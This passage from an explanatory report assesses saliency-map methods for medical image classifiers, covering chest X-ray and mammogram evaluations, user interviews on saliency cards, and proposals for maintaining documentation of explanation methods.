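| Signal | NIH | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
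| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.618 |
| Concentration of the SHAP map | 0.454 | 0.556 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.646 | 0.685 |

The study didn't test integrated gradients, but its version of SHAP is closely related and averages over many baselines, drawn from 50 other X-rays. LIME's score also changed, from roughly chance at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi.

At NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated Grad-CAM maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right. When Chapagai and colleagues added Grad-CAM concentration to a warning system tuned at NIH, the system therefore performed worse in Hanoi. Much of the reversal between hospitals probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each one.

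Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still scores high. The study also didn't have radiologists read the maps. The study is still good evidence against treating a heatmap on the lungs as a sign that a finding is correct.

### The record

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and reader | For developers who suspect a shortcut, such as a chest tube | Benefit unknown |
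| Output explained | Raw score for "pneumothorax" on the upright X-ray, minus the raw score on the baseline | Established |
| Baseline | Black image; black pixels always score zero | Established |
| | Best baseline for chest X-rays | Unknown |
| Steps | 25, as in the tests by Arun and colleagues; remaining error | Unknown |
| Software | Needs access to the network's gradients | Established |
| | Package, version and pixel scaling | Unknown |
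| Repeatability | Same network, X-ray and settings: same map | Established |
| | Retrained network: average structural similarity below 0.5 | Measured |
| | Patient movement or a lower X-ray dose | Unknown |
| Test results | Location of disease: worse than an average of earlier patients' markings | Measured |
| | Random weights: maps stay more alike than maps of two different X-rays | Measured |
| | Keeping the highlighted parts: 0.711, against 0.683 for a random mask | Measured |
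| Known failures | A dark sign of disease can get little or no score | Established |
| Uses not supported | Outlining or measuring a pneumothorax | Measured |
| | Confirming that a finding is correct | Measured for Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP; unknown for this method |

The first row names developers because there is little reason to expect radiologists to benefit. Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which clinicians performed no better with the prediction and a saliency map than with the prediction alone. That study used integrated gradients, but on photographs of the eye, so the entry for chest X-rays stays "unknown".

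An entry marked "measured" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests used other networks, possibly with another baseline, and none used the hospital's own X-rays.

### Mammograms tested with their own detector

A manufacturer can test the network it sells instead of relying on results from other networks. Lago and colleagues demonstrated this for their scorecard with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius. It performed perfectly on such images but did worse on denser breasts. For the test, they reduced the lesion radius to 5 mm so that the detector would make some mistakes.

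The study compared two saliency methods. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to measure how much each one contributes to the output.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The heatmaps changed with the X-ray dose and with rotation, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Ablation CAM overlapped significantly better with the lesion |
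| Fidelity | Covering the brightest region lowered the detector's accuracy for Ablation CAM but not for Eigen CAM |
| Usefulness | Not tested |

Synthetic images make poor overlap easier to interpret. If the two halves of the data differ only in the lesion, a detector that separates them must be using the lesion, so poor overlap is more likely to be a problem with the map. Eigen CAM's weak results make sense because its calculation doesn't use the output that the map is supposed to explain.

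The details are less convincing. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move during a scan. Covering a random region of the same size would have been a useful control for the fidelity test. Lago and colleagues present a case where covering the brightest region changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction unchanged, and interpret this as a sign of higher fidelity. It seems closer to a sign of low fidelity, since the prediction evidently didn't depend on the region that the map had ranked first.

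The results support choosing Ablation CAM over Eigen CAM for this detector and these images, but they don't show that either method works on real patients or helps a radiologist. Faster R-CNN already draws a box around each suspected lesion, so a heatmap would have to add something beyond the lesion's location to be useful.

### What a hospital can learn from the record

If the heatmap shows a bright patch beside a dark area at the top of a lung, a radiologist with only the picture might conclude that the classifier had not used the dark area. With the record, the radiologist would know that a black baseline can produce this map even when the classifier relies on the trapped air. They would also know not to measure the pneumothorax from the patch, and not to accept the finding just because the patch is in a sensible place.

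The hospital could also decide what to work on first. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flagged findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. Checking the cut-offs for flagging a finding is even more urgent. With cut-offs tuned at NIH, the same network detected 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) there but only 0.8% at Stanford. A hospital with a few hundred labeled X-rays should use them to adjust the cut-offs before it studies any heatmaps.

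The manufacturer can fill in the "unknown" entries. It can look up the software version and pixel scaling, and it can measure the remaining error and the effects of other baselines and small movements by running the network on X-rays it already has. To find out whether the maps help radiologists, it would have to compare their work with and without the maps, as in the study of neurosurgeons described earlier.

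## Whether documentation changes how people choose methods

A record helps a hospital only if someone reads it and makes a better choice because of it. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from nine interviews that Boggust and colleagues conducted to evaluate saliency cards.

### Nine interviews

The participants were three machine learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Boggust and colleagues recruited four of them through their professional network and five through an open call in their organizations and on Twitter. The video interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and each participant received a $30 gift card.

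Eight participants had used saliency methods before. The interviewers asked them how they chose a method, explained the ten attributes and asked them to rank these by importance. They showed example cards only after the ranking. They used chest X-rays to discuss five attributes with the radiologist, who was new to saliency methods.

All eight experienced participants had chosen methods because earlier work used them, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. They rarely considered how the algorithms differed, and many were unsure whether their method suited the task. Similarly, in the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, people often chose between conflicting explanations based on the methods' reputations.

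These are the numbers of participants who gave each attribute each rating:

| Attribute | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Input sensitivity | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hyperparameter dependence | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Determinism | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model agnosticism | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Perceptual correspondence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic directness | 2 | 3 | 4 |
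| Minimality | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Computational efficiency | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that users' priorities often conflict, so no method is ideal for everyone. Users' ratings do differ, but "unimportant" usually means indifference. For example, five people didn't care about speed, but none wanted a slow method. Users' wishes were most clearly opposed on minimality, where one developer explicitly preferred a less minimal map. Most of the conflict comes from the methods, because users have to give up one property to get another.

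In MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, Boggust says that no two participants had the same priorities. This is weak evidence that their priorities conflicted, because eight people who answered at random would almost certainly all differ too. Ten attributes with three possible ratings each allow 59,049 different sets of ratings.

### What the interviews can't show

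The interviews are good evidence that experienced users lack a principled way to choose a method. They also suggest that the attributes help people say what they need. One developer at first expected every method to be "faithful" but later asked for label and model sensitivity but not input sensitivity. A software vendor could act on that request much more easily than on a general wish for faithfulness.

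The interviews are poor evidence that saliency cards lead to better choices. Boggust and colleagues report that participants could compare cards and pick a well-suited method within a few minutes, but the study had no control group, and nobody checked whether the choices were better. The paper also doesn't list which method each person picked, or whether it differed from the one they already used. The people who designed the cards ran the interviews, so some of the praise may have been politeness. Since the experienced participants ranked the attributes before they saw any cards, a one-page list of ten questions might have helped them just as much.

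A "better" choice of method is hard to measure because it depends on the standard used. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, a study with 166 people. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods, but Grad-CAM improved people's understanding of the model the most, and guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. A card that steered someone from Grad-CAM to guided backpropagation would have led to better mathematical scores but less understanding of the model.

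A fair experiment would fix the task first. Researchers could train a model to rely on a dark feature in an X-ray, confirm that it does, and ask people to choose a method and settings that would reveal this. Half would get saliency cards and half would get the original papers. If 40% chose well with the papers, about 95 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with the cards.

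### When an unchanged map is correct

The computational biologist doubted one of the tests behind the cards, which checks whether a method responds to meaningful changes in the model. With a black-box model, it is almost impossible to guarantee that a change is meaningful. If a layer is redundant, randomizing it changes nothing important, and the test would wrongly penalize a method whose map stayed the same.

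Suppose a network computes 3*a* + *b* + 0 × *h*, where *h* is the output of a whole layer. Randomizing that layer doesn't change the network's output for any input, so a faithful map shouldn't change either. Real networks can come close to this, as Binder and colleagues found when they randomized a late layer of ResNet-34.

The objection is sound for tests that randomize a single layer, but much weaker for tests that randomize all of them. Boggust and colleagues suggest splitting model sensitivity into narrower attributes, such as sensitivity to layer randomization. Also recording the change in the network's output, as recommended earlier for cascading tests, would address the problem more directly.

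### What a blank means

Boggust and colleagues' summary table lists 33 evaluations as rows and 25 methods as columns, and most of its 825 cells are empty. Evaluation papers typically test only some methods, and researchers who introduce a method often compare it on only a few metrics, as Stassin et al. point out. Integrated gradients has many results, while sufficient input subsets has few.

Methods are hard to compare when they have been given different tests. Suppose one method has passed 8 of 12 tests and another has passed 3 of 3. The second might have failed the other nine if they had been run on it. A card should show the number of tests next to the number of passes, and comparisons should use only the tests run on both methods.

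An entry can be blank even though someone has run the test. Boggust and colleagues' repository invites volunteers to fill gaps and gives XRAI as an example, because it "has not been tested on any input sensitivity tests". But the 2021 benchmark described earlier had already measured XRAI on deletion and insertion, which saliency cards count as input sensitivity tests. The invitation was still there in February 2026. "No result recorded as of this date" would be a more accurate entry than "untested".

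Some cells need no experiment. Completeness and linearity are mathematical properties, so anyone who knows a method's formula can often settle them on paper.

The filled cells also need careful reading. Boggust and colleagues used controls, such as random scores, to decide between pass, fail and inconclusive when an evaluation included them, and otherwise had to interpret the paper's claims. For instance, Grad-CAM's score in the chest X-ray test that kept only the highlighted pixels might look respectable to a reader who didn't know that a random mask did better. The card should therefore state whether the verdict is based on a control.

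### Adoption and upkeep

Anyone can propose a new card, add test results or suggest a change to the framework through the public repository of saliency cards. By February 2026 the repository had 154 commits (saved sets of changes) and no formal releases. In July 2026 the MIT Visualization Group's page listed it with 19 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and one fork. Outside contributors normally make a fork, or copy, before proposing a change, so a single fork suggests few outside contributions. These counts don't measure how many people read the cards, since anyone can read them without starring or forking the repository.

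Later researchers have tended to design new formats rather than add to this one. Günther and colleagues wrote their own cards and leave user studies to future work. Gipiškis and Kurasova say they based their format on model cards and datasheets, and they don't cite saliency cards. A new format can be justified. The scorecard by Lago and colleagues, for example, reports measurements on one particular device. But each new format also divides the small number of people willing to fill in records.

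Model cards are a better guide to what happens when a documentation format becomes popular. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. If saliency records follow the same pattern, they will describe the algorithm well but omit most of the evidence about when it fails.

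More popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, a study of 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, found that every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or people may put more work into documenting datasets that are already popular.

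Liang and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. The new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This gives developers a reason to write cards, and the method developers in the saliency card interviews hoped for the same benefit. However, downloads measure popularity, and saliency cards were meant to replace the habit of choosing methods by popularity.

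### Software that runs the tests

Several interview participants wanted results for their own data and models, and discussed software that would run tests and generate a customized card. Much of the testing software already exists.

The Quantus package scores saliency maps for a model and dataset that the user loads. According to the *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, it can handle images, time series, tables and text, and a companion package, MetaQuantus, helps users identify which metrics are reliable. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) provides image datasets and an interface for measuring faithfulness and agreement with human markings. For medical images, mednet's *Saliency Generation and Analysis (classification)* describes scripts that generate saliency maps, then measure how much of the model's output the maps account for and how well they match what people expect.

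OpenXAI calculates its metrics automatically from data and explanations. Ma and colleagues built OpenHEXAI on it to add tests with people. OpenHEXAI uses tabular datasets, trained models and six saliency methods, and each participant makes 20 predictions in a web application. The software calculates how often people accepted the AI's wrong predictions or rejected its correct ones. It also helps researchers estimate how many participants they need and what the study will cost. A similar setup could test whether people who use a card to choose a method then make better decisions.

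The automatic tests need a modest amount of computation. Suppose a developer runs the deletion test on 200 images with two replacement colours and 20 steps, for three saliency methods, a random order and an edge detector. That takes 40,000 runs of the model, as many as ten RISE maps at 4,000 runs each.

With a little extra code, such software could fill in the test scores, settings, random seeds, package versions and running times, but users would still have to decide which scores matter. Quantus' *User guidelines* tell users to define what a good explanation means in each experiment, and warn that explanations of a model that isn't robust can't be expected to be meaningful. That warning goes a little too far, since a developer debugging an unstable model especially needs an accurate account of its behaviour. It does apply to the scores, which may reflect the model's faults rather than the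 method's.

Automation also makes it easy to run dozens of tests and publish only the favorable ones. The software should record every run, including those the researcher leaves out of the paper.

Generating documents automatically doesn't keep the format in use, either. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a toolkit that automates model cards. The toolkit had 396 stars and 82 forks, far more than the saliency cards repository, but nobody had updated its code since July 2023 when the index recorded it in 2024.

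### Who should do the work

Gipiškis and Kurasova say their metric card adds minimal work but don't report how long one takes to write. They propose adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, starting with workshops and expanding if it proves useful. Reviewers would check that a card exists and that its key fields have enough detail. Gipiškis and Kurasova consider a mandate the strongest form of enforcement but hope that voluntary use can come first.

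A checklist would probably produce more cards, but not necessarily correct ones. Gipiškis and Kurasova's own card for the deletion metric has every field filled in and still gets the direction of the score wrong. Conference rules also don't apply to methods already in use, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, or to companies that sell software without publishing papers. For older methods, conferences could ask anyone who publishes a new evaluation to submit the results to the existing cards. This would take far less work than writing a card, and the researcher would already have the numbers.

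Machine-readable templates would make those submissions easier to use. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest the text format JSON. A hospital could then search for every method tested on chest X-rays, and software could reject an entry that lacked a baseline or didn't state whether lower scores are better. The format needs a free-text field too, because a "pass" alone for integrated gradients wouldn't record the difference between signed and absolute scores.

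Gipiškis and Kurasova sensibly propose having language models draft only the factual fields, but a model may still fill in a fact that the paper omits. Arun and colleagues, for example, didn't specify the colour of their baseline image. A language model might guess "black", and a reader couldn't distinguish that guess from a reported setting. Each drafted entry should include the sentence from the paper that supports it or be marked "not stated".

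Language models may be more useful for updating cards than for writing first drafts. A model could search new papers for tests of methods that already have cards and propose updates for a person to check. Such a search could have found the missing XRAI results. The person who accepts an update should add their name and the date, so readers can tell a current card from an abandoned one.
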